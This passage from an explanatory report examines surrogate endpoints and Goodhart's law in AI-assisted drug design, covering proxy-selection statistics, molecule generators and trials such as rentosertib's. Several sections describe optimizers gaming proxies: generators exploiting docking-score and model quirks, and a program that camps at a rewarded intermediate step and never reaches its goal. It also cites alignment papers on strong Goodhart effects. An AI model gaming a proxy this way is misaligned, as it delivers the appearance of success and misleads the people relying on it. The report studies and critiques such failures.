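The method uses the earlier trial to draw two curves, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients, showing the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. The new trial provides only surrogate values. A computer bends the old curves at random, reads off an outcome for each new patient, and calculates the difference between the treated and untreated groups. It repeats this several hundred times. The resilience probability is the share of runs in which the treatment does harm, so a low value is reassuring despite the name. The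 resilience bound is a cautious estimate of the benefit, such as the value that the treatment effect exceeds in 90% of runs. The resilience set contains the amounts of bending for which that bound stays at zero or above.

Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in viral load. They estimated a 1.4% probability of the paradox. The resilience bound was above zero, but it fell below zero when they allowed the curves to bend much more.

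The result therefore depends on how much the researchers consider it plausible for the curves to bend, which a single earlier trial can't settle. They also assume a mathematical form for the curves, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The example is also an easy test, because the outcome, viral load, is itself a surrogate and both trials used antiviral drugs. A low risk for those drugs doesn't justify relying on the CD4 count to judge interleukin-2.

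Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, address the first weakness by using several earlier trials. Their method estimates how much the curves vary from the differences between those trials, so researchers no longer have to choose the amount. In simulations, the most flexible version of the method usually came close to the true probability of the paradox. For example, its average estimate was 3.4% when the true probability was 2.9%.

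The example with real data was less convincing. Hsiao and Parast used data on patients with schizophrenia and treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate trial. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was a 30-item one. They set aside one psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and another whose patients did not, then estimated the risk of the paradox for each from the remaining 26. The estimates were 15% and 2%, which they present as evidence that the method can tell the two apart. But the standard errors were about 35 and 31 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

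The method also treats the new trial as another draw from the same population as the earlier ones. That may be reasonable when a familiar drug is tested at a new hospital. But if every earlier trial tested a statin, the variation between them would not show how much torcetrapib's curve might differ from theirs.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address the problem Ma and colleagues raised, that an average can conceal harm to individuals. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the data are compatible with many patterns of individual benefit and harm. Liu and colleagues consider a range of these patterns and score the surrogate by how well it predicts individual benefit in the worst of them. If the data don't rule out that the patients whose surrogate improves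 are the ones who get worse, the score shrinks toward zero, which amounts to advice not to rely on the surrogate.

This caution means the method may reject a useful surrogate. To apply a score to a new population, Liu and colleagues also assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same pattern of results in both populations, so that only the mix of patients differs. They illustrate the method with trials in chronic kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months to predict the change after two years. This is easier than most predictions from surrogates, because the surrogate and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart.

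## What stronger optimization does to a proxy

Validation shows how well a proxy predicts the true goal across ordinary cases, but drug designers look for the molecule with the best score out of thousands. That score is unusually likely to contain a large error in the molecule's favor. The harm depends on how many candidates they search and, even more, on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

### Picking the best of many candidates

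A simple model treats a candidate's score as the sum of two parts:

Proxy = true value + error

The error covers everything that moves the proxy without a matching change in true value, including chance, flaws in the measurement and off-pathway effects. Suppose true value and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Because the two vary equally, error accounts on average for half of a candidate's high score.

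The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the score overstates its value by about twice as much, so anyone who takes the score at face value will be more disappointed. This kind of overstatement probably helps explain why bevacizumab looked better in the breast cancer trial that won its approval than in later ones.

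Selecting on a noisier proxy yields worse candidates. If the error has a variance of 4 instead of 1, only a fifth of a high score is real, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of 1.4. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a more general formula that lets the error depend on the true value. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the real share of a very high score is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). This share stays the same however large the search becomes, so with normal errors, a proxy that was useful to begin with remains worth maximizing.

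A proxy becomes less informative about the top candidates as selection gets stricter, because their scores are close together. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between proxy and true value among the top candidates falls toward zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A designer can trust that the top 1% are better than average but has little reason to prefer the first candidate to the fifth.

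### Rare but very large errors

Huge errors are almost impossible in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed one they are rare, but common enough that a large search will find some. As a crude example, suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a dud. Its true value is 0, no better than a candidate picked at random, but a flaw in the test gives it a score of 20. All the other candidates behave as before.

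| Candidates searched | True value of the winner, normal errors only | True value of the winner, one dud in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search of 100 candidates usually includes no duds, but a search of 10,000 almost always includes at least one, and a dud then gets the highest score. If the duds were toxic rather than useless, the last figure would be negative. Ordinary validation would give little warning, because the duds lower the overall correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.65, and a validation study of 100 candidates would probably include none.

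El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a smoother version, in which errors follow a power law, so extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors have a thicker tail than the true values, the correlation between proxy and goal can become negative among the top candidates. Their rule of thumb for such cases is that, with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

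Those figures hold only for that kind of error. When the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, selection works well, because an extreme score usually belongs to an extremely good candidate. Drugs may partly fit this pattern, since a few excellent cancer drugs accounted for most of the years of life gained through early access.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as selection on the proxy becomes stricter:

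| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens to the true value |
|---|---|
| None | It rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative among the top candidates |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although the proxy stops being informative among the top candidates |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The normal model is benign. For the weak form, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker than a normal one. Past a certain cutoff, stricter selection keeps raising the proxy but leaves the average true value exactly where it was. This does no harm beyond the wasted effort. (They define the weak and strong forms by correlation, so their labels don't always match the table.)

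In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors, so a stricter cutoff selects for large errors and therefore for bad candidates. In one version, doubling the cutoff reduces the average true value to about a quarter. A lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, because only the very worst candidates can then produce an extreme score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under heavy optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is persuasive, since even the simple dud example has a breaking point that a small sample would miss. The first is harder to accept, because errors that are large but unrelated to true value lead back to an average candidate, not the worst one. *Fragility of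 Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that allowing any imperfection in a proxy, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. But it also notes that the proxy in the proof is unnatural and that most natural proxies should do well if the conditions on them are strict. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular score has dangerous errors.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

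A proxy can also fail because it omits something, even if it has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A program maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

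Their first theorem is that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the program could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the program takes attention away from diversity and well-being.

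Reaching the floor is not always bad, so the second theorem adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that gains in other attributes can't make up for lowering one attribute indefinitely. If compactness holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can't fall below 0, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is much worse than a starting point of (3, 3), with a true value of 6, but slightly better than a starting point of (2, 2), with a true value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases,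 so it can't explain the difference. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor on the attributes is low enough, and a floor of 0 is too high in this example.

From (2, 2), x can rise to 4 with y held at 2 before the resources run out, which brings the true value to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a point then reduces y to 0, so almost all the harm comes from the final, small increase in the proxy.

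Neth also objects that compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies fail in such cases too. Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that the best possible state keep at least one omitted attribute above its floor, which implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor now, and that any state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the present. This implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. In the example, (3, 3) meets Actual Balance and (2, 2) does not.

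Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already establishes that the omitted attributes end up at their floors. It is still useful to ask whether it holds for a given proxy. If a drug score omits toxicity, for example, the worst possible toxicity is clearly worse than having no new drug.

However, the model fits molecules only loosely. It assumes that giving up some of an attribute the proxy omits always yields more of one it includes, but making a molecule more toxic does not automatically make it bind more tightly.

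A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a program that can reach a valuable goal through a useful intermediate step. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the program must then spend a long time in an ordinary state that brings little. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that large reward for every moment spent at the intermediate step, the program collects more by staying there and never reaches the goal. Surrogate endpoints carry a similar risk because they reward a step on the way to health.

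### Early molecule generators

Chemists can test only a tiny share of possible drugs. *Deep learning for molecular design* (Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of 10^23 to 10^60 drug-like molecules, while chemists have made only about 10^8 compounds. Design programs therefore propose molecules and rate them with a scoring function, a formula or model that stands in for laboratory tests. Many scoring functions include docking, in which software fits a molecule into a pocket of the target protein and estimates how tightly it binds. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts itself to produce more molecules like those that scored well.

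The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* argues that a flawed score does limited damage when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, but more when a generator optimizes it. In the dud example, duds stayed at one in 1,000 however long the search went on. A generator that learns from its top-scoring molecules will make duds more common, because any duds among them become patterns for the next batch.

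In *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers*, Ghugare, Miret and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of neural network to design molecules for five proteins. The simplest network did worse than the others on most tasks but got unusually high docking scores, because its molecules were long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms, which the docking software overrated. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes a related failure, in which a generator adds long, flexible, greasy chains to a molecule. The chains improve the docking score by touching more of the protein, but they make the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to cross cell membranes.

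Such molecules look wrong to a chemist, but *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, by Renz and colleagues, argues that the usual measures of success miss some subtler failures. The team took three sets of molecules with known activity against a protein and split each set in half. They trained a model on the first half to predict activity, then used three different generators to maximize its score. Two control models rated the generated molecules without influencing the search. One was trained on the same half of the data from a different random starting point, and the other was trained on the second half.

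The optimized score rose, while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. If the generators had been finding truly active molecules, all three models should have given similar scores. Renz's team concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks in one model.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but explained it differently. They held out ordinary molecules that no model had seen and found the same gap there, before any generator had run. For one protein, even the molecules that scored highest on the first model, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control model trained on the other half of the data. The data sets were small, with fewer than 850 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones, so the models had learned somewhat different things.

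On this account, much of the gap is the overstatement that the normal model predicts for any high score. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the models agreed on ordinary molecules, and started the generators from similar molecules. The gap almost disappeared in these tasks, though they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out some exploitation in the original experiment.

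The chemistry was still poor. Some of the generated molecules had repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains with sulfur–sulfur bonds, and no sensible chemist would choose them as drugs. The control models scored these molecules highly because all the models had been trained on similar data and made the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a molecule is good.

### Results from 2026

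Newer generators include large language models. In *MOLRGEN*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026) trained one with 128 billion parameters to design molecules for about 4,500 protein pockets. The reward, which ranged from 0 to 1, combined docking with properties such as ease of synthesis. When the model proposed 16 molecules for a target, training raised their average score from 0.32 to 0.45 but the best score only from 0.60 to 0.64. The untrained model reached 0.66 when given 48 tries. Part of the rise in the average may reflect fewer invalid or repeated answers, which count as zero.

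The trained model's molecules were less varied, which makes the remaining errors more dangerous. If a docking program overrates one family of molecules, a narrow list may fail entirely because it lacks the alternatives a varied list would contain. Formont and colleagues describe docking scores as imperfect predictors of how tightly molecules bind in experiments.

In *Closing the Prior-Posterior Loop* (2026), a language model used each docking result to revise its designs. It started from methotrexate, an existing drug with a docking score of −9.11 (lower is better). Within ten rounds the score improved to about −10.65. One run did this by replacing part of the drug with a ring structure that made more contact with the protein. That change may be a real improvement, but greasy chains improve docking scores in much the same way, and the experiment judged success by the same score the model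 was optimizing.

Some designers use a proxy for the proxy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) describes using neural networks to predict docking scores because docking itself is too slow for a search that rates tens of thousands of molecules in each round. The search can then go wrong where a docking score is inaccurate or where the network predicts that score inaccurately.

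The most encouraging result comes from *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), which tested four current generators on 25 docking tasks and required each successful molecule to meet limits on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. On proteins held back from development, between 1% and 56% of proposed molecules met every requirement, depending on the generator. Simonyan and colleagues inspected molecules from all four generators by eye and saw no unrealistic structures. The limits seem to prevent the crude failures of earlier work, although the tests also allowed only 1,000 to 3,000 scored molecules per task, which may be too few to reach the rarest errors. Inspection can't show whether the molecules bind, and Simonyan and colleagues still warn that generators might exploit their docking program.

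Crude failures still occur in some fields. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a program that designs crystals, with a reward based partly on predicted stability. The program first drifted toward crystals made of a single element, and also toward a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds that the prediction model wrongly rated as extremely stable. The researchers changed the reward after each failure, and one version raised the program's success rate on a standard benchmark from 13.4% to 39.3%. The true gain may be smaller because the benchmark shares some components with the reward, but optimizing the imperfect score was clearly worthwhile.

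### Remedies

The normal model gives a rough idea of what different safeguards can achieve. The table shows the average true value of the candidate a designer would choose out of 1,000.

| Method | True value of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|
| One score | 2.3 |
| Average of four scores that have half their error in common | 2.5 |
| Average of four scores with independent errors | 2.9 |
| One score, then an accurate laboratory test of the top ten | 3.0 |
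| A perfect score | 3.2 |

Using several scores helps most when they make different mistakes. If they share half their error, no number of them can raise the result above about 2.6. Experiments by Langevin and colleagues suggest that four models trained on the same data may be little better than one. A slower physics simulation is a better check on docking than a second docking program of the same kind.

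Averaging also does little to screen out duds, because a score of 20 on one test and 0 on another averages 10, which still wins. The designer has to require a good result on every test. If one candidate in 1,000 wrongly passes each test, and the tests' flaws are unrelated, only one in a million wrongly passes both. The limits in PMO-Dock impose this requirement, and so does the reward in MOLRGEN, which multiplies the scores so that a zero on any test makes the total zero. Ghugare and colleagues likewise dealt with the strings of carbon and nitrogen by adding scores for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

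Purely random error can be reduced more simply, by repeating the measurement. Docking the same molecule twice can give two different scores, and Simonyan and colleagues found that three separate runs gave more stable results than one run at twice the thoroughness. Repetition does not correct the scores of molecules that the software overrates every time.

An uncertainty penalty lowers a molecule's score when the model has little basis for its prediction, for example because the molecule is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates are familiar, with a typical prediction error (standard deviation) of 0.5, and half are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 2. Choosing the highest raw score nearly always picks an unfamiliar candidate, whose true value averages about 1.4. A penalty large enough to exclude the unfamiliar candidates raises this average to about 2.7.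 However, it also keeps the search close to known chemistry, and a generator is partly meant to look beyond that. The penalty also fails when a prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

Stopping early limits the damage from any remaining flaw. Renz's team suggested ending the search when the control scores stop rising. This requires holding back much of the data, which makes the main model worse, and small projects may not have enough to spare. Neth favors a similar rule, under which people stop when things are getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. People need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much, but for a drug even that requires an experiment.

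Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose continually changing the proxy so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most and least, while holding the others fixed. They prove that this reaches the best possible state. But as Neth points out, this method requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

Laboratory tests are the most direct remedy because they don't depend on the scoring function being right. They work less well as a final filter after a very large search. In the dud example, a search of 10,000 candidates contains about ten duds, and more than half the time they fill all ten places on the list for laboratory testing, so every test fails. Those failures are useful only if the designers retrain the scoring function on them before searching again, and *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends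 repeated retraining on varied, experimentally verified data. The tests should also include some molecules with middling scores. Otherwise, retraining can correct scores that were too high, but the designers won't find the good molecules that were scored too low.

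## Would AI drug designers make surrogate failures worse?

A molecule that passes every laboratory test may still fail in people. Companies that design drugs with AI, like other drug companies, often judge them in trials by a surrogate, and an effect on that surrogate can be the result they need for approval. They can also use the surrogate before any human test, by having a program score molecules on their predicted effect on it, or on something further removed from patients' health, such as binding to a protein. AI can also create a new surrogate by finding a pattern in patients' data, or measure an existing one in place of a human reader.

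Design programs can exploit errors in a predicted score because they can rate huge numbers of molecules. The other uses are newer, and examples of both appeared in 2026.

### Rentosertib's lung trial

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI program to choose the target, a protein called TNIK that is involved in scarring. It used another to generate the molecule and a third to forecast trial results. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule worth developing.

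The surrogate is forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. In a trial of 71 patients, FVC rose by an average of 98 mL over 12 weeks in those taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 mL in those taking a placebo. Patients on the other two doses did not improve meaningfully, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. One of those doses was 30 mg twice a day, the same daily total. Taking the full amount at once produces a higher peak in the blood, which may matter. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the best result from three groups that small usually overstates the true effect.

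Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico then skipped the usual larger mid-stage trial and moved to a late-stage trial in China. In *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, McTiernan (2026) writes that 320 patients at 47 centers will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and that the main outcome is how fast their FVC declines. Insilico announced on September 9, 2026, that the first patient had received a dose.

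FVC is a reasonable surrogate, since it falls as the lungs scar and patients who lose it quickly tend to die sooner. But slowing its loss doesn't guarantee fewer deaths or hospital stays. In October 2025, FDA approved another drug for the disease, nerandomilast, after a trial of similar design. The drug slowed the loss of FVC but did not significantly reduce the combined rate of flare-ups, hospital stays for breathing problems and deaths.

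Rentosertib's trial is too small to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Even if a fifth of the 320 patients died during the year, there would be only 64 deaths, and a trial needs about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% lower death rate. The same would be true of a drug designed by hand. Rentosertib is more uncertain because its mechanism is new. The approved drugs act on other proteins, so their trials can't show what else blocking TNIK does in the body.

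### AI-read liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) is a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. It can lead to liver failure, but this usually takes many years, so trials rely on biopsies. The FDA granted accelerated approval to resmetirom in 2024 and to semaglutide for MASH in 2025 because they improved what pathologists saw in liver tissue. Pathologists often disagree about the same slide, which adds noise to trial results.

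The company PathAI built an AI tool, AIM-NASH, to make these readings more consistent. It scores fat, inflammation, "ballooning" (swollen, injured cells) and scarring, and a pathologist accepts or rejects each score. In early 2025, European regulators accepted it for use in trials. That December, it became the first AI tool that FDA had qualified for drug development (FDA, 2025).

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI compared the tool with a panel of expert readers. The tool agreed with the panel about as well as individual pathologists did on fat and scarring, and better than they did on inflammation and ballooning. This is good evidence that the tool reads slides accurately, but not that patients whose slides improve will live longer.

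The distinction matters in MASH because some features predict survival better than others. In Joszt and Younossi (2026), *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality*, the liver specialist Zobair Younossi explains that the stage of scarring predicts death, while the presence of MASH adds no predictive value once scarring is taken into account. Trials count MASH as resolved mainly when ballooning and most inflammation have gone, so AIM-NASH's largest improvements over human readers are on the features that predict survival least.

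*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (2024) found that PathAI's scores strongly predicted which patients with advanced scarring would get worse. But this is a correlation among patients, and the same kind of evidence supported suppressing extra heartbeats.

A more precise reader can also detect smaller effects. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* (2025) reports that the tool found statistically significant drug effects that manual reading had missed. Some of those effects may be valuable. But if regulators accept any statistically significant change, better measurement lets them approve drugs based on smaller changes, which was Ellis Unger's worry about dystrophin. Regulators could avoid this by also requiring a minimum size for the change.

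Companies also have several AI readers to choose from. HistoIndex (2026) announced in June that its own system had found a robust improvement in scarring in a mid-stage trial of zabopegdutide, another MASH drug. A company that could pick its reader after seeing the results would have several chances to succeed. Nothing suggests that this happened with zabopegdutide, and requiring companies to name the reader before the trial starts would prevent it.

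### Aging clocks

An aging clock is a model that estimates a person's biological age. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews clocks based on proteins in the blood. A trial to show that a drug extends healthy life would take decades, so aging researchers badly want a surrogate.

Insilico tested rentosertib on six such clocks, using stored blood from 42 of the 71 patients. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* (2026) reports that treated patients scored younger than placebo patients on all six. The largest effect came after four weeks in patients taking 30 mg twice a day, who scored 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks that estimate chronological age.

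That was one of the doses that had not meaningfully improved lung function. The dose with the best lung results, 60 mg once a day, had no detectable effect on the clocks trained to predict death, Insilico's scientists told reviewers of Zhavoronkov (2026), *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*. A company would therefore have chosen a different dose by those clocks than by FVC. With about ten patients in each group, either choice could be wrong. The effect on many of the clocks had also shrunk by week 12.

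Insilico's scientists acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish slower aging from healthier lungs. All six of the independently built clocks use blood proteins, and lung disease changes many of those proteins, so a drug that helped only the lungs could lower the age that every clock estimates. The clocks' agreement impresses the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, but it is weaker evidence of slower aging than it seems.

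Judging rentosertib by aging clocks is also somewhat circular. In *AI Meets IPF*, scientists who worked on the drug write that they had built aging clocks into the AI system that finds targets. If clocks helped to choose TNIK, a good result on similar clocks partly confirms that the drug did what its designers selected it to do. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* (2026) warns that any clock may overestimate or underestimate a given treatment's effect, and that nobody can currently know which in advance.

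No regulator approves drugs based on an aging clock. A US government program, PROSPR, is trying to produce the evidence for a different measure of aging, which combines tests of movement, thinking, mood, vitality and the senses. IFP expects that qualifying a truly new biomarker could take decades, since even bone density took twelve years when the trials had already been done.

### How AI design could cause more failures

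AI is currently better at making molecules than at working out which ones will help patients. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, summarizes a paper he wrote with Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell and others. They note that databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, while only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. AI can add many more such molecules without much increasing the number of drugs that reach the market. Scannell is mainly concerned with predictive validity, which is how well a measurement predicts the outcome people care about. More data and better models mostly produce wrong answers faster when predictive validity is low.

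This concern is about laboratory measurements, but it also applies to surrogates. A program that designs molecules to change a surrogate can only be as good as the surrogate, and many accepted surrogates have little evidence behind them. IFP cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis testing whether drugs that improved the surrogate also helped patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations between the two.

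The number of candidates is also likely to grow. Insilico says it has chosen 31 molecules for development, each after making and testing only 60 to 200 compounds. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi expect more and more candidates. They expect companies to press FDA to accept shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases to require no traditional trial of whether the drug works.

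More candidates alone would increase the number of bad approvals but not their share, because good drugs would increase in proportion. More approvals could also slow confirmatory trials, a problem Epstein and Niazi do not discuss. If approvals on surrogates doubled but the number of willing patients did not, each trial would take longer to enroll, and useless drugs would stay on sale longer.

Drugs with new mechanisms may be a greater danger than a larger number of drugs. As torcetrapib showed, the evidence for a surrogate may not carry over to a drug that works differently. AI could more often lead companies to mechanisms on which a surrogate has not been tested, as it did with TNIK. So far, though, the industry has moved toward familiar targets. Shaywitz cites figures from Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, showing that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development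 in 2024 involved 37 heavily studied targets. Fewer new targets now enter the pipeline each year than a decade ago. If AI is used mainly to make more drugs against familiar targets, the existing validation of surrogates will carry over fairly well.

Financial incentives will probably push AI toward diseases with quick surrogates. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) describes a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumors. FDA based about 92% of blood cancer approvals on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumors. Other differences between these cancers may explain some of the investment gap. Still, a company that can design drugs quickly gains most where trials are also quick, so AI is likely to put the most pressure on the surrogates that give the fastest results.

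### Why the damage may be limited

Optimization needs feedback, and results from humans arrive slowly. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts the average length of clinical development at 10.5 years, during which the company can't change the molecule. A design program can learn from thousands of docking scores in a day, but a single FVC result may take years. The program therefore can't search for quirks in a human surrogate the way molecule generators found them in docking software.

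This protection is weaker when a laboratory test closely imitates the surrogate. A company can measure in mice how much plaque an antibody removes, or how much micro-dystrophin a gene therapy produces, and improve both without any human data. Those surrogates are also close to the drug's immediate action and far from the patient's health. HbA1c and FVC are harder to imitate in a laboratory test.

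Slow feedback also delays correction. If a surrogate is misleading, designers may not find out until the first outcome trial ends, by which time they may have started many similar drugs. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a related argument about AI research in general, that systems improving against benchmarks without real-world results would only appear to improve.

AI might also predict off-pathway harm, the most common explanation for the failures of earlier drugs, before a drug reaches patients. This is plausible for known kinds of toxicity, where a model has many past examples to learn from, but rare harms are harder to predict. Prediction alone would not have saved torcetrapib's patients, because Pfizer already knew that the drug raised blood pressure and went ahead. Owl Posting argues that warnings have little influence once human trials have begun, since acting on them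 is expensive and the company has already committed itself, so predictions of harm are most useful while chemists are still choosing the molecule. Even with rentosertib, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, although four of them were also taking nintedanib, which can injure the liver.

AI's most valuable contribution would be better surrogates. Koller argues that a deeper understanding of disease could give trials earlier and more meaningful results, and Teslo expects AI to help by finding promising biomarkers and analyzing many trials together, though both see limits. Shaywitz, who once worked on biomarkers at Merck, points out that researchers can validate an early signal only by observing both the signal and the later outcome, which takes years no matter how good the analysis is. A company that pays for this validation also can't stop competitors from using the result.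 AI can't make companies share their trial data either, and the lack of sharing slowed the work on bone density.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has speculated that trials could take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that a drug's higher chance of success does not make its trial faster, because patients still have to enroll and the disease still has to run its course. Teslo favors more high-quality surrogates to shorten trials. That would help only if the surrogates stayed reliable for AI-designed drugs.

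### An illustration with invented numbers

AI could make ineffective drugs more likely to pass a surrogate test, but it could also produce more drugs that work. Suppose 20% of candidates work, and the surrogate improves with 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, 180 working drugs and 240 others would pass, so 43% of the drugs that pass would work.

| Scenario | Candidates that work | Share of the rest that pass | Working drugs that pass | Other drugs that pass | Share of passing drugs that work |
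|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| AI tunes drugs to the surrogate | 20% | 90% | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| AI tunes drugs and finds better ones | 50% | 90% | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| AI only finds better ones | 50% | 30% | 450 | 150 | 75% |

The calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning the number of drugs that work divided by the number that don't:

Odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of working drugs / pass rate of the rest)

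At the starting point, the odds that a candidate works are 0.25 before the test and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 after it passes, which is a probability of 43%. If tuning raises the pass rate of candidates that don't work to 90%, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 and the test provides no information. AI design would then have to raise the share of candidates that work from 20% to 43% to get back to the same probability. If tuning raised that pass rate only to 60%, a share of 33% would be enough.

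Even in the third scenario, where a larger share of passing drugs work than at the start, the number of useless drugs that pass nearly doubles, from 240 to 450. The number of good drugs that pass rises by more, from 180 to 450, so patients may be better off overall if the useless drugs are harmless. If some are harmful, as torcetrapib was, the balance could be worse. Regulators would also rely entirely on the quality of the designs, because the trial would pass good and useless drugs equally often.

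The effect of AI therefore depends on which figure rises faster, and there is little evidence on either. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that drugs discovered with AI passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average. The sample was small and predates the current generation of AI, but the results suggest that early AI methods produced molecules that people tolerated better but that were no more likely to treat disease. Many Phase II trials also use surrogates, so success there may reflect either figure.

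Teslo gives osteoporosis as an example of how predictive tests can raise the share of drugs that work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts the human response well. Late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed 84% of the time, compared with about 58% across all diseases. If AI helps scientists build tests this good for other diseases, the improvement in candidates could easily outweigh any tuning to surrogates, but it probably won't if AI mainly searches more molecules with existing tests.

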